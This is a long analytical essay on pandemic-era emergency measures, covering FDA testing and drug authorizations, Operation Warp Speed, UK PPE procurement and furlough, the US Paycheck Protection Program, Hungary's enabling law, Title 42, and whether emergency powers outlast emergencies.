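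Until 29 February the only authorized test came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022) describes how that test failed. The FDA authorized it on 4 February, a day after receiving the complete application. Within a week, ten public health laboratories reported that one component did not work, and an FDA official later concluded that contamination during manufacturing had caused the fault. The FDA assumed that dozens of laboratories were using the test anyway, until it learned on 21 February that only seven were.

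On 29 February the FDA changed its policy to let qualified laboratories start testing at once, provided that they checked their own tests and applied for authorization within 15 business days. South Korean officials, who had a similar emergency power, met private test makers on 27 January and authorized the first company's test a week later. By the end of February the country had capacity for more than 10,000 tests a day.

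Evans and Clayton argue that the FDA had no authority over in-house tests and call its intervention "possibly the deadliest regulatory overreach in U.S. history". The legal argument has held up fairly well, since a federal court in Texas threw out a later FDA rule on such tests in March 2025. The claim about deaths is much harder to support. One of their sources estimates that earlier lockdowns would have saved 36,000 lives, but that estimate concerns social distancing, not testing. Laboratories also had trouble getting virus samples to check their tests against. Of 226 test developers who told the HHS Office of Inspector General that they had tried to get samples, 173 found it at least somewhat challenging.

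The FDA's review did have some value, since it found design or validation problems in 82 of the 125 applications it examined for laboratory-made diagnostic tests. But the agency probably should have adopted its 29 February policy three weeks earlier. That policy let laboratories start testing first and undergo review soon afterwards.

### Antibody tests

Antibody tests show whether people have had the virus, not whether they have it now. On 16 March the FDA let companies sell them without review if they had validated the tests themselves, notified the agency and labeled them properly. Shah and Shuren, two senior FDA officials, explain in *Insight into FDA’s Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* that the agency wanted early data on how far the virus had spread and wanted to save its reviewers for tests that could diagnose current infections.

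By the end of April, companies were selling 164 of these tests. West, Kobokovich and colleagues (2021) note in *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* that some sellers had previously marketed scar lotions or "male enhancement powder". The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests, mistakenly believing they would diagnose current infections. The manufacturer had advertised a specificity of 97 percent, meaning that 97 out of 100 people who had never had the virus would test negative, but the true figure was close to 20 percent.

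Even a decent antibody test can mislead when few people have had the disease. Suppose that 50 people in a town of 1,000 have been infected, and a test detects 90 percent of past infections with a specificity of 95 percent. It will identify 45 of the 50, but it will also give a positive result to about 48 of the other 950, so more than half of the positive results will be false. With a specificity of 80 percent, there would be 190 false positives.

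On 4 May the FDA gave manufacturers ten business days to apply for authorization and set the same accuracy levels, 90 and 95 percent, as minimums. By November it had removed 167 tests from its list of allowed tests. Jeffrey Shuren and a colleague at the FDA later admitted in a medical journal that the March policy "was flawed", according to the trade publication MD+DI.

Rushing the tests to market gained very little. For surveys of how far the virus has spread, accurate tests matter more than a wide choice of brands, and a few weeks of checking by government laboratories would have removed many of the worst tests. The laboratories began checking only in April, after the bad tests were on sale.

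### Hydroxychloroquine

On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine and a related drug, chloroquine, for hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial. According to the memo explaining its later reversal (FDA, 2020), its evidence at the time consisted of laboratory experiments on the virus, treatment guidelines from other countries, a brief report on 100 Chinese patients and a French study of 20. The French researchers measured how much virus patients carried, not whether they survived, and did not assign the treatment at random.

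President Donald Trump promoted hydroxychloroquine and said he was taking it. Ebbs (2020), in *FDA revokes permission to treat COVID-19 with hydroxychloroquine*, reports that the FDA revoked the drug's authorization on 15 June, eleven weeks after granting it. By then the FDA had calculated that the recommended doses were too low to stop the virus and that higher doses would be toxic. A randomized trial with 150 patients had found no effect on how quickly they cleared the virus, and a much larger British trial had found no effect on deaths. Doctors were also reporting serious heart problems in patients who took the drug.

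It is hard to say how much harm the authorization itself did. Hydroxychloroquine was already approved for malaria, lupus and arthritis, so doctors could prescribe it for COVID-19 anyway, and many did. The authorization mainly added supplies from the national stockpile and the FDA's endorsement.

### Britain's RECOVERY trial

The large British trial was RECOVERY, which Peter Horby and Martin Landray of Oxford University set up in March 2020. It enrolled its first patient on 19 March, nine days after they drafted the plan. By early June it had more than 11,000 patients in about 175 hospitals.

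The trial was quick because hospital staff had little to do for it. Once a patient agreed to join, a computer assigned them at random to the usual care or to that care plus one of several drugs. One group on usual care served as the comparison for all the drugs, and the researchers could drop a drug or add another without starting a new trial. Staff filled in a short form when the patient died or went home, or after 28 days, and the researchers got further data from National Health Service records. There was no placebo, so patients and doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting, but this matters less when the main outcome is death.

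In the RECOVERY trial, 27 percent of patients given hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25 percent of those given usual care. Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, had a very different result. The researchers gave it to 2,104 patients and compared them with 4,321 others.

| Patient's condition on joining | Deaths within 28 days, usual care | Deaths within 28 days, dexamethasone |
|---|---|---|
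| On a ventilator | 41.4% | 29.3% |
| On oxygen but no ventilator | 26.2% | 23.3% |
| Neither | 14.0% | 17.8% |

Dexamethasone saved roughly one life for every eight ventilated patients treated. The researchers announced the result on 16 June, and British hospitals adopted the drug the same day. Until then, the World Health Organization had advised against routine steroid use. Doctors relying on their own impressions would also have struggled to notice the benefit, because across all patients the drug cut the death rate only from 25.7 to 22.9 percent, and it may have harmed those who did not need oxygen.

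Most other trials were too small to give a useful answer. Two FDA officials, Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock, later examined 2,895 arms of COVID-19 treatment trials and found that only about 5 percent were both randomized and large enough. Britain's RECOVERY trial had the advantage of a national health service whose leaders asked every hospital to take part. Even so, it shows that a government in a hurry can get good evidence without waiting years for it.

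### Operation Warp Speed

Developing a vaccine often takes ten years or more. On 15 May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint program of the health and defense departments. It aimed to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. The program backed six vaccines based on several different technologies, so that if one failed, others could still succeed.

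Vaccine trials normally have three phases, the first testing safety in a few dozen people and the last testing protection in thousands. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, compares the program of that name with normal practice.

| Step | What changed | What stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Some companies used safety data from earlier vaccines of the same type or ran the studies alongside human trials | Every company tested its vaccine's effects in animals |
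| Small human trials | Companies combined or overlapped phases, and one cut a six-month review of results to three weeks | Early safety and antibody results came before large trials |
| Large human trials | They began before phase 1 had finished | Companies assigned tens of thousands of people at random to vaccine or placebo |
| Manufacturing | Large-scale production began during the trials | The FDA still reviewed manufacturing quality |
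| FDA decision | Half the participants had at least two months of follow-up after their last dose, instead of the usual six months for everyone | FDA staff reviewed the data and outside experts debated it in public |

The government took on much of the vaccine makers' financial risk. In July 2020, it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorized the vaccine. Pfizer funded its own research, but the government paid for Moderna's trials and factories. By the end of 2020, the government had committed about $13 billion across the program. Officials also gave priority ratings to 18 supply contracts under the Defense Production Act, much as the War Production Board had done for steel in 1942.

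Pfizer and Moderna both began their large trials on 27 July. Pfizer's had about 43,500 participants. From a week after the second dose, 162 people in the placebo group fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 8 in the vaccine group. Because the groups were the same size, the vaccine's efficacy was about 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent. In Moderna's trial, with about 30,400 people, the numbers were 185 and 11, for an efficacy of 94 percent. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

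The FDA came under pressure to relax its requirements. In the fall the White House held up the FDA's guidance calling for two months of follow-up, a requirement that in practice ruled out an authorization before the presidential election. The FDA published the requirement anyway on 6 October, in briefing papers for its outside advisers, and Trump complained of a "political hit job".

Companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021, short of the program's production target. But the first doses arrived on time, and the vaccines worked.

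Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in that year. They fitted a model of how the virus spreads to reported deaths in 185 countries and territories, then ran it again without vaccines. When they used excess deaths instead, meaning all deaths above the normal level, the estimate rose to 19.8 million. The model assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines, although more deaths would probably have led to more lockdowns. In 2025, John Ioannidis and colleagues assumed the virus was much less deadly and estimated that vaccines saved about 2.5 million lives through 2024.

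Both estimates cover every vaccine in use, including Chinese ones developed without Warp Speed. They also measure the benefit of having vaccines at all, which is larger than the benefit of having them sooner. Even so, the benefit of speed was very probably large compared with $13 billion.

### Risking money and skipping the trial

Suppose a vaccine has a 40 percent chance of working and its factory costs $500 million. A government that builds the factory during the trial has a 60 percent chance of wasting the whole sum, an expected loss of $300 million. Building early gets a working vaccine to people months sooner, and the public still doesn't receive one that fails. The U.S. government had promised up to $2.1 billion for Sanofi and GSK's vaccine, which produced too weak a response in older people in December 2020 and never reached the American public.

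The FDA saved time on hydroxychloroquine by authorizing it before anyone had run a proper trial. Patients bore the risk of a mistake, and the mistake could have gone unnoticed for much longer if British hospitals had not been running a trial. Acting sooner gains nothing if the product doesn't work (*D* is then zero). Building a factory early still allows a trial to show whether the product works, but authorizing a drug without a trial leaves that unknown.

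Warp Speed did take some risks with people's health. Trial volunteers had less animal data behind them than usual, and the public got vaccines with shorter follow-up. The trials were also too small to detect very rare side effects. If none of 20,000 vaccinated people has a particular reaction, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 7,000. GAO reports about 11 severe allergic reactions per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine, which is too rare for the trial to measure. But four more months of follow-up would not have solved this, because finding rare reactions requires more people.

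### Was the vaccine process still too slow?

Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine by 13 January 2020, before the United States had confirmed a case, but Americans waited eleven months for the vaccine. Some critics wanted to replace part of the large trials with challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect young volunteers. This could have shortened the 15 weeks between the start of Pfizer's large trial and its first results. But researchers would first have had to produce the virus and find a safe dose, and results in healthy young adults would have been weak evidence of how well a vaccine protected older people. British researchers infected their first volunteers only in March 2021, in a study that did not test vaccines.

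Critics also point to delays in the last few weeks before authorization. Pfizer and the FDA agreed to drop an early analysis planned for when 32 participants had fallen ill, and by the time Pfizer looked at the data in November there were 94 cases. Pfizer applied for authorization on 20 November. Britain approved the vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the FDA did, when more than 2,000 Americans were dying of COVID-19 each day.

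Some of that delay was probably avoidable, and earlier doses for nursing homes would have saved lives. But the FDA also had to consider whether people would trust the vaccine. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said they would take one fell from 72 percent in May 2020 to 51 percent in September, amid fears of a rushed approval, then rose to 60 percent by November. The FDA's public insistence on its requirements may have contributed to that rise, though the good trial results came out around the same time.

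The most convincing criticism is that governments should have risked more money. In 2021 a group of economists including Susan Athey and Michael Kremer estimated that capacity to vaccinate 3 billion people a year was worth about $17 trillion to the world, or roughly $5,800 per person vaccinated. Governments were paying between $6 and $40 per person. Building more factories in the summer of 2020 would have let most people get a dose sooner, without making the trials smaller.

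## What happened when COVID-19 rules bypassed tenders, checks and parliaments?

Operation Warp Speed risked public money on vaccines but kept the trials that would show whether they worked. Governments buying masks, paying wages and closing borders in the same months were less careful about which checks they kept. Most had good reason to skip slow procedures in March 2020, but much less reason to skip checks that take a few hours or to still claim urgency a year or two later.

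### Britain's high-priority lane

An open tender in Britain usually takes at least 40 to 65 days. In March 2020 health officials told the Treasury that only two weeks' stock of some protective equipment remained. Procurement law already let public bodies buy without competition in cases of extreme urgency that they could not have foreseen. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) found that the government had awarded £10.5 billion of contracts without competition by the end of July.

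The government had appealed to the public for equipment, and more than 15,000 suppliers replied. Some went straight to ministers, who kept asking officials what had happened to their offers. In March officials set up a separate mailbox for suppliers recommended by ministers, members of Parliament, senior health staff and other prominent people. This became the high-priority lane, or VIP lane. Suppliers in it got a quick reply, a caseworker and help improving their offers. They then went through the same technical and financial checks as everyone else.

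In November 2020, the National Audit Office found a gap between success rates inside and outside the lane. The UK COVID-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, found a similar gap using newer data in its July 2026 report on purchasing, the *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026).

| Source | Lane suppliers who won contracts | Other suppliers who won contracts |
|---|---|---|
| National Audit Office | 47 of 493 (9.5%) | 104 of 14,892 (0.7%) |
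| Hallett | 54 of 430 (13%) | 160 of 15,194 (1%) |

These figures don't prove favoritism, because the lane may have attracted better offers, as officials who worked on it told the inquiry. But the contracts provide little evidence of better offers. Only 11 percent of lane contracts went directly to manufacturers, against 28 percent of the others, and average prices in the lane were higher. After all the checks, 21 of the 117 lane contracts (18 percent) had a quality problem, compared with 19 of the other 257 (7 percent). Hallett warns that the data are incomplete, and lane contracts may have cost more partly because officials signed them earlier, when prices were higher.

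Campaigners took the government to court over contracts with three suppliers, two of which had gone through the VIP lane. In January 2022 the High Court ruled the lane unlawful because it broke the duty to treat suppliers equally. Local Government Lawyer's *Use of VIP lanes in government PPE procurement unlawful, High Court finds* (2022) reports the judge's reasoning that a large order or a scarce product was a fair reason to look at an offer first, but a recommendation from a senior person was not. The judge also thought both lane suppliers would very likely have won their contracts anyway, so she made no formal declaration against the government.

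Hallett found no corruption in the final decisions to award or reject contracts, but did find favorable treatment. Of the 36 people who referred successful suppliers, 15 were connected to the governing Conservative Party. One supplier, a fashion company owned by a friend and past donor of the minister Michael Gove, won seven contracts worth about £164 million. Gove said he had no influence over the awards. Labour politicians also referred suppliers. Rachel Reeves referred about 20, and officials turned them down.

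The public learned about this slowly. The health department published 94 percent of its contract notices for directly awarded protective equipment after the 30-day legal deadline. *More than 30 senior Tories named in new Covid PPE ‘VIP lane’* (Geoghegan and Corderoy, 2026) describes referral records that the government released only in October 2026, after a five-year legal fight.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026) concludes that the lane "should not have been set up". An expert witness to the inquiry found no equivalent in any other country, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had none either, though all of them were buying in the same market under the same pressure. Officials needed some way to sort thousands of offers, but they could have used quantity, price and delivery date.

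### The stock nobody could use

British governments spent about £14.9 billion on protective equipment, and the UK government wrote off £9.9 billion of it, including losses on equipment that wasn't faulty. The health department's accounts for 2020–21 break down an earlier write-off of £8.7 billion. About £4.7 billion of it reflected the fall in market prices after the panic. Another £2.6 billion was for equipment unsuitable for the health service but possibly useful elsewhere, £0.8 billion was for surplus stock likely to expire, and £0.7 billion was for items that nobody could use.

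Most of the loss came from buying large amounts of equipment when prices were highest. Officials did not know how much hospitals already held, and until May 2020 they set their targets using worst-case models. A competitive tender would not have shown them hospital stocks, but a database would have, and the government could have built one in any year before 2020. Hallett accepts that too much equipment was better than too little.

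Fraud was a smaller loss. The department estimates that it lost £256 million to fraud, about 3 percent of the £8.6 billion it spent on protective equipment between March and June 2020. By December 2024 it had recovered £63 million of the money lost to fraud.

The best-known failed contract was with PPE Medpro, a new company that Michelle Mone, a Conservative peer, had recommended to the lane. In mid-2020 it agreed to supply 25 million sterile surgical gowns for £122 million. The contract allowed no more than one gown in a million to be non-sterile. A manufacturer normally proves this by measuring the microbes on sample gowns, setting a radiation dose to kill them and testing the results. According to the summary of the High Court's judgment in *Department of Health and Social Care v PPE Medpro Limited* (2025), Medpro never produced evidence that this had been done.

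The court awarded the government the full £122 million in October 2025. It also criticised the department, which had an agent in China who could have inspected the gowns there. The department didn't reject them until December 2020, months after they had reached Britain, and the judge ruled that this was too late to count as a valid rejection. The government could still claim damages, but not the £8 million it wanted for storage, because its evidence for that was poor.

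Medpro went into administration the day before the judgment. It owed £148 million with interest, and a year after the payment deadline it had still not paid (Mahmood, 2026, *It’s been a year since Tory peer Michelle Mone-linked PPE firm missed*). *Mone and Barrowman sued personally as liquidators chase PPE Medpro millions* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company's liquidators are suing six people and five companies, including Mone and her husband, Doug Barrowman. Both deny wrongdoing. A criminal investigation is still open, and the inquiry is withholding its chapter on Medpro until any criminal case is over.

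### The Paycheck Protection Program

In the United States, Congress created the Paycheck Protection Program on 27 March 2020 to stop small firms from laying off their staff. A firm with 500 or fewer workers could borrow two and a half times its average monthly payroll, up to $10 million. If it spent most of the money on wages, the government would repay the loan. Banks handled the applications, but the government took all the risk and paid them a fee for each loan. The banks could rely on what borrowers certified about themselves.

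Lending began a week after the law passed, and the first $349 billion was gone in 13 days. When the program closed in May 2021, it had made more than 11 million loans worth about $800 billion.

Nobody knows how much of it went to fraudsters. The inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which ran the program, estimated in 2023 that $64 billion of the loans, about 8 percent, were potentially fraudulent. He put the total at over $200 billion when he included a second program of disaster loans. The agency itself put likely fraud across its pandemic programs at $36 billion. Much of the disagreement is about what to count. The inspector general counted loans with warning signs, such as several applications from one internet address. The agency argued that many of these proved legitimate when staff reviewed them, since a family or an accountant's clients may share a connection. The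 true figure is probably between the two estimates, but neither method is good at finding real businesses that lied about their payroll.

The money also saved fewer jobs than the government suggested. Officials said in 2020 that the program had supported 51 million jobs, but that was roughly the borrowers' entire workforce, and most of those people would have kept their jobs anyway. The economist David Autor and colleagues used payroll records to compare firms just small enough to qualify with firms slightly too large. They estimated in 2022 that the program preserved two to three million years of employment, at a cost of $170,000 to $257,000 each. An average job cost an employer about $58,000 a year in pay and benefits, so only 23 to 34 percent of the money reached workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. The rest went mostly to business owners and their creditors. Some of that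 was useful, since it paid rent and may have kept firms open, but it was a poor return for a program meant to protect paychecks.

Congress did not limit the first round of loans to firms that had lost sales, because checking sales would have taken time and the United States had no ready system for it. It added such a test for second loans in December 2020.

### Paying through the payroll

Britain paid wages more directly. On 20 March 2020 it announced that it would cover 80 percent of the pay of workers whose employers had no work for them, up to £2,500 a month. Employers already reported each worker's pay to the tax authority every payday, so the tax authority could check claims against those reports. It accepted only workers who had been on the payroll before the announcement, which prevented employers from inventing employees afterwards.

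The scheme opened on 20 April, a month after the announcement, and money arrived within about six working days. That was slower than the American loans, but the wait mattered less than it might have because firms knew the money was coming and would cover wages back to 1 March.

The tax authority estimates that about 5 percent of the £70 billion it paid out, or £3.5 billion, was lost to fraud and error. That is somewhat lower than the American inspector general's 8 percent, though the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Payroll records could confirm that a worker existed, but not whether he was secretly still working. Britain's clearer advantage was that it paid for people who had stopped working, whereas an American firm could get a loan in 2020 without losing a single customer. Relying on payroll records also excluded people, including some who had changed jobs in the wrong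 week.

The British government also ran a loan scheme for small firms that spring, but without such records. Bounce Back Loans offered up to £50,000, with a full government guarantee and almost no checks. Ross and Kehoe (2026), in *Boris Johnson's government was warned a Covid loan scheme was vulnerable*, put the cost to taxpayers at £12 billion. Before the scheme opened, the head of the state bank that oversaw it warned ministers of the fraud risk and asked for a written order to proceed. Lenders could not check whether an applicant had already borrowed from another bank until a month after the launch, when more than half the money had been lent.

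Relight My FOIA's *Covering blushes* (2026), a blog post by a journalist who has pursued the records in court, cites an official estimate that Britain's support schemes lost £10.9 billion to fraud and error. Getting money back has been hard. In late 2025 the government invited people to return support they should not have received. Eight respondents repaid a total of £108,785 in business grants, according to a ministerial answer, UK Parliament's *Fraud* (2026). That total excludes loans because borrowers repaid those to their lenders.

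### Hungary's enabling law and Britain's Coronavirus Act

Hungary's constitution let the government issue emergency decrees, but each one lapsed after 15 days unless parliament extended it. On 20 March 2020 Viktor Orbán's government proposed a law to extend them all in advance, arguing that the virus might stop parliament from meeting. The opposition offered to support the bill if it expired after 90 days, but the government refused. The government lacked the four-fifths majority needed to rush the bill through, so it waited a week, and parliament passed the bill on 30 March by 137 votes to 53.

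Hungary's COVID-19 law let the government suspend or override other laws by decree for as long as the emergency lasted. Parliament could take the power back, but Orbán's party held two-thirds of the seats. The law also suspended by-elections and made spreading falsehoods that hampered the response to the virus a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

Some of the decrees had little to do with health. One halved state funding for political parties. Another created a special economic zone around a Samsung factory in Göd, a town with an opposition mayor. It gave the factory's local business tax to the county, which Orbán's party controlled. The government said it needed the money for the crisis. Police opened dozens of investigations into the new crime, but few led to charges.

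Hungary's parliament ended the emergency on 18 June 2020, after eleven weeks, although critics had predicted that Orbán would never give up the power. But a second law that took effect the same day let the government declare a new kind of health emergency without parliament's approval. A full emergency returned in November 2020 and lasted, with renewals, until mid-2022. By then parliament had amended the constitution to allow an emergency because of a war in a neighboring country, and the government declared one over Ukraine. The government used the new emergency to tax banks and airlines by decree, and parliament was still extending it in 2025.

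Britain's Coronavirus Act went through faster. The Commons passed the bill of more than 300 pages in one day, 23 March 2020, without a recorded vote, and it became law two days later. Its provisions ranged from registering deaths to detaining people who might be infectious. Most of it was to expire after two years, which members of several parties thought too long. In only a few days of bargaining, they got the government to add a Commons vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary powers, a safeguard that Hungary's law lacked.

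| Power | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary's enabling law | 31 March 2020 | 18 June 2020 |
| Hungary's later COVID-19 emergency | November 2020 | Mid-2022 |
| Hungary's Ukraine war emergency | May 2022 | Still in force in 2025 |
| Most temporary parts of the Coronavirus Act | 25 March 2020 | By 25 March 2022 |
| England's lockdown rules | 26 March 2020 | February 2022 |

The Commons renewed the Coronavirus Act at all three reviews, but ministers dropped many of its powers early. A few lasted six months longer than planned. The Crown Prosecution Service checked more than 200 charges that police had brought in the first year under the Act's power over infectious people, and found them all wrong. In most cases, officers had confused the Act with the lockdown rules.

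That confusion is understandable, because ministers imposed the lockdown under a public health law of 1984, not the Coronavirus Act. The 1984 law let them make urgent rules first and ask Parliament afterwards. The first lockdown rules took effect on 26 March, and the Commons did not debate them until 4 May. Ministers then changed the rules repeatedly, sometimes publishing them hours before they applied. The Coronavirus Act's sunset clause and regular votes did not cover these rules, and the 1984 law is permanent and still in force.

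Hungary's law gave far broader power than Britain's, and Orbán's government used it for purposes less related to the virus. Speed can't fairly be blamed for most of that difference, because Hungary's parliament spent longer on its law than the Commons spent on the Coronavirus Act. But it is hard to see why Orbán's government needed to rule by decree without a time limit, since his party had two-thirds of the seats and could have passed almost any health measure within days.

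### Title 42

On 20 March 2020 the CDC ordered US border agents to turn back people who arrived by land without valid papers. It relied on a 1944 law, in Title 42 of the US Code, that lets health officials bar entry to the country to keep out a contagious disease. Ordinary immigration law gives people who reach the United States the right to ask for asylum, but under Title 42 agents could expel them within hours, usually to Mexico, without hearing their claims.

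The public health argument was that migrants would spend days in crowded border stations, where the virus could spread to other migrants, staff and local hospitals. In March 2020 there was no vaccine and hardly any testing, so the danger was real. But the order did not apply to American citizens, permanent residents or truck drivers, and foreigners could still fly in from many countries.

There is strong evidence that immigration control was a main purpose of the order from the start. The New York Times reported in May 2020 that Stephen Miller, President Trump's immigration adviser, had looked for ways to use health powers at the border before COVID-19, including during a mumps outbreak. Martin Cetron, the CDC official in charge of quarantine, refused to support the order because he saw no sound health reason for it. Anne Schuchat, then the agency's deputy director, later told a House committee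 that most of the evidence did not support the policy. The Associated Press reported that Vice President Mike Pence told the CDC's director to issue the order anyway.

Agents carried out about 2.8 million expulsions before the policy ended in May 2023, more than four-fifths of them under President Joe Biden, who kept it but exempted children traveling alone. Fewer people than that were expelled, because expulsion carried no legal penalty and many tried again. The share of people caught more than once in a year rose from 7 percent in 2019 to 27 percent in 2021. Each new attempt meant more contact with border staff, even though the policy was meant to limit infection.

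The border order was harder to end than to start. In April 2022 the CDC decided that it was no longer necessary. A federal judge in Louisiana blocked that decision, partly because the agency had not asked for public comment first. The government had also skipped public comment when it issued the order in 2020, saying there was no time. In November another judge found the whole policy unlawful, but a group of states asked the Supreme Court to keep it in place, arguing that more migrants would strain their services. The Court kept it in place while it considered the case, although it had earlier stopped a national ban on evictions and a vaccine rule for large workplaces. In dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that "the current border crisis is not a COVID crisis". The policy ended on 11 May 2023, when the federal health emergency expired.

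Whatever the order's purpose in its first weeks, the states' case shows that it had been repurposed by the end. They were asking to keep a disease-control measure because of its effect on immigration.

### Would basic checks have cost lives and jobs?

Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary, said the approach was to "deal with any legal headaches later" because saving lives came first. Sellers of protective equipment could find another buyer within hours, and nurses were wearing bin bags. Similarly, a small American restaurant with two weeks of cash could not wait for an auditor to review its loan. This urgency was a good reason to skip a two-month tender or a full review of every loan, but a much weaker reason to skip checks that take an afternoon.

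British officials were already checking companies within 24 to 48 hours, and within four hours for promising offers. From May 2020, after most of the early deals had gone through, the National Crime Agency also compared 6,269 companies with its fraud intelligence and found 40 higher-risk ones. Checking Medpro's sterilization records would have meant asking for documents that an honest supplier of sterile gowns should already have had. Skipping such checks saved no time when the equipment was bad, because officials had to hold back doubtful stock when it arrived and did not finish checking it until June 2023.

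The American loan programs could have run similar checks. A federal oversight committee found in 2023 that borrowers obtained $5.4 billion from the two small business programs using 69,323 questionable Social Security numbers, which a computer could have compared with government records. The inspector general found another $3.6 billion in loans to recipients who appeared on the Treasury's list for preventing improper payments.

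These checks have drawbacks too. The automatic screening that the agency added in January 2021 delayed many honest borrowers, some of them for weeks, and missed people who used their real names but invented a business. The finance researchers John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Prateek Mahajan found that suspicious lending by online lenders was four times as high in 2021 as at the start of the program. By then the first panic was over, and the government had had months to arrange a comparison with tax returns.

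Britain's testing program had the same problem. In July 2020 its managers asked the Cabinet Office to approve about £1.1 billion for laboratories. Theodore Agnew, the minister responsible, complained that he had less than a day to decide, even though everyone had known for more than three months that testing would be vital. He did have to decide quickly, but only because ministers had kept changing the target number of tests and officials had kept rewriting the plan.

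## Why do some emergency powers outlast the emergency?

The border order under Title 42 survived into 2023 largely because state governments wanted it for reasons other than disease control. The economist Robert Higgs's 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*, which follows the American government through two world wars and the Depression, tried to explain why such powers survive. In what he called the ratchet effect, government stays larger after a crisis than it would have been without one. American government was already growing before 1941, so growth between 1940 and 1950 doesn't by itself show a ratchet effect.

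Several mechanisms could produce a ratchet. A new agency has staff who want to keep it open and who know more about its work than the legislators who might close it. People come to depend on a new program. New York's rent control grew out of the federal price controls of 1943, and some tenants still have it. Expectations also change. About 4 million Americans paid income tax in 1939 and more than 40 million in 1945, by which time most people regarded paying it as normal. Finally, each emergency sets a precedent. Franklin Roosevelt's officials copied much of the National Recovery Administration of 1933 from the War Industries Board of 1918. Higgs thought changed beliefs mattered most, because they weaken resistance to the next expansion.

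### How general is the ratchet?

Federal spending fits the ratchet theory only loosely. It rose from about 10 percent of the economy in 1940 to over 40 percent in 1944, but fell back to about 11 percent by 1948. It climbed again during the Korean War and has stayed above 15 percent ever since. The Cold War explains much of that, though, and the ratchet theory is about spending that stays high after the danger has passed.

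Many emergency powers did end, including those of the War Production Board, the Treasury's authority to buy troubled assets and most of Britain's Coronavirus Act. In Verfassungsblog's *From the War on Terror to Climate Change* (2022), the legal scholar Alan Greene contrasts the response to 9/11 with the response to the pandemic. Barely a month after 9/11, Vice President Dick Cheney was talking about a "new normalcy", and many of the counter-terrorism powers adopted then became permanent. Greene thought pandemic powers were much more likely to lapse, and some governments even lifted their lockdowns too early.

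Greene suggests several reasons why counterterrorism powers might outlast pandemic powers. It is easier to prove that a lethal virus exists than that a secret group is planning an attack. Governments may also come to see terrorism as something to manage rather than defeat, so there is no point at which to give the powers up. And a lockdown can't apply only to a "suspect community", so voters live under it too and have a reason to want it ended. These explanations are plausible, but he doesn't tally which powers lapsed.

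He also warns that many countries stretched their ordinary law to permit lockdowns in 2020 instead of declaring a formal state of emergency, and that a later government could cite this precedent in a less obvious emergency. *COVID-19, Counter-Terrorism and Emergency Law*, which Ní Aoláin wrote as the United Nations' expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, found that some countries had discarded or substantially revised their pandemic powers. But many others had already repurposed their counter-terrorism agencies and powers to fight the virus, usually without notifying the human rights bodies that are supposed to monitor emergencies.

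Higgs's ratchet is too strong as a general law and works better as a description of some emergency powers. A defender of Higgs could answer that even the powers that ended left precedents. That is true, but every government action leaves a precedent, so no evidence could refute a ratchet defined that way.

### The National Emergencies Act

In 1973 a special Senate committee found that the United States had been in a state of emergency for forty years. Four declarations were still in force, including Roosevelt's for the banking crisis of 1933 and Harry Truman's for the Korean War. The committee counted 470 provisions of federal law that gave the president extra powers in an emergency.

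Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Two years after it passed, the act ended the powers that depended on the four old declarations. It also set rules for new ones. A president has to publish each declaration and name the statutes he is using. The emergency ends after a year unless he renews it, and every six months Congress is supposed to consider a vote on ending it. Originally, a simple majority of each chamber could end an emergency by passing a resolution, without the president's signature.

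Yearly renewal proved a weak check because the president who holds the power also decides whether to keep it. He only has to publish a short notice, with no hearing. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, while militants were holding American hostages in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents have renewed the emergency every year since.

In 1983 the Supreme Court removed the stronger check when it struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case. The legislative veto had let Congress overrule the executive without the president's approval. Since Congress amended the National Emergencies Act in 1985, it has needed a joint resolution to end an emergency, and the president can veto that. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a president can keep an emergency in force with the support of 34 of the 100 senators.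 In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of two-thirds.

That was also the first time either chamber had voted to end an emergency, although for more than forty years the Act had called for reviews every six months. In March 2025 House leaders passed a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count toward the Act's deadlines, which stopped members from forcing a vote on Trump's tariffs. Congress has used the Act to end an emergency only once, in April 2023, when Joe Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency a month before he had planned to end it himself.

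About fifty national emergencies were in force at the start of 2026. Most support sanctions on foreign governments, companies and individuals. The sanctions would lose their legal basis if the emergency ended, so presidents keep renewing the declarations, even when the problem is decades old.

### The Defense Production Act, 1950 to 2026

By contrast, most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress acts. Congress passed it in September 1950, less than three months after North Korea invaded the South, and modeled much of it on the War Powers Acts of World War II. *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, lists the Act's seven original titles and what became of them.

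| Title | Power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| I | Put defense orders first and allocate materials | In force |
| II | Requisition property | Lapsed 30 June 1953 |
| III | Give loans, subsidies and purchase guarantees to expand production | In force |
| IV | Cap prices and wages | Lapsed 30 April 1953 |
| V | Settle labor disputes | Lapsed 30 April 1953 |
| VI | Restrict consumer and property credit | Lapsed 30 June 1953 |
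| VII | General provisions, including agreements between firms | In force |

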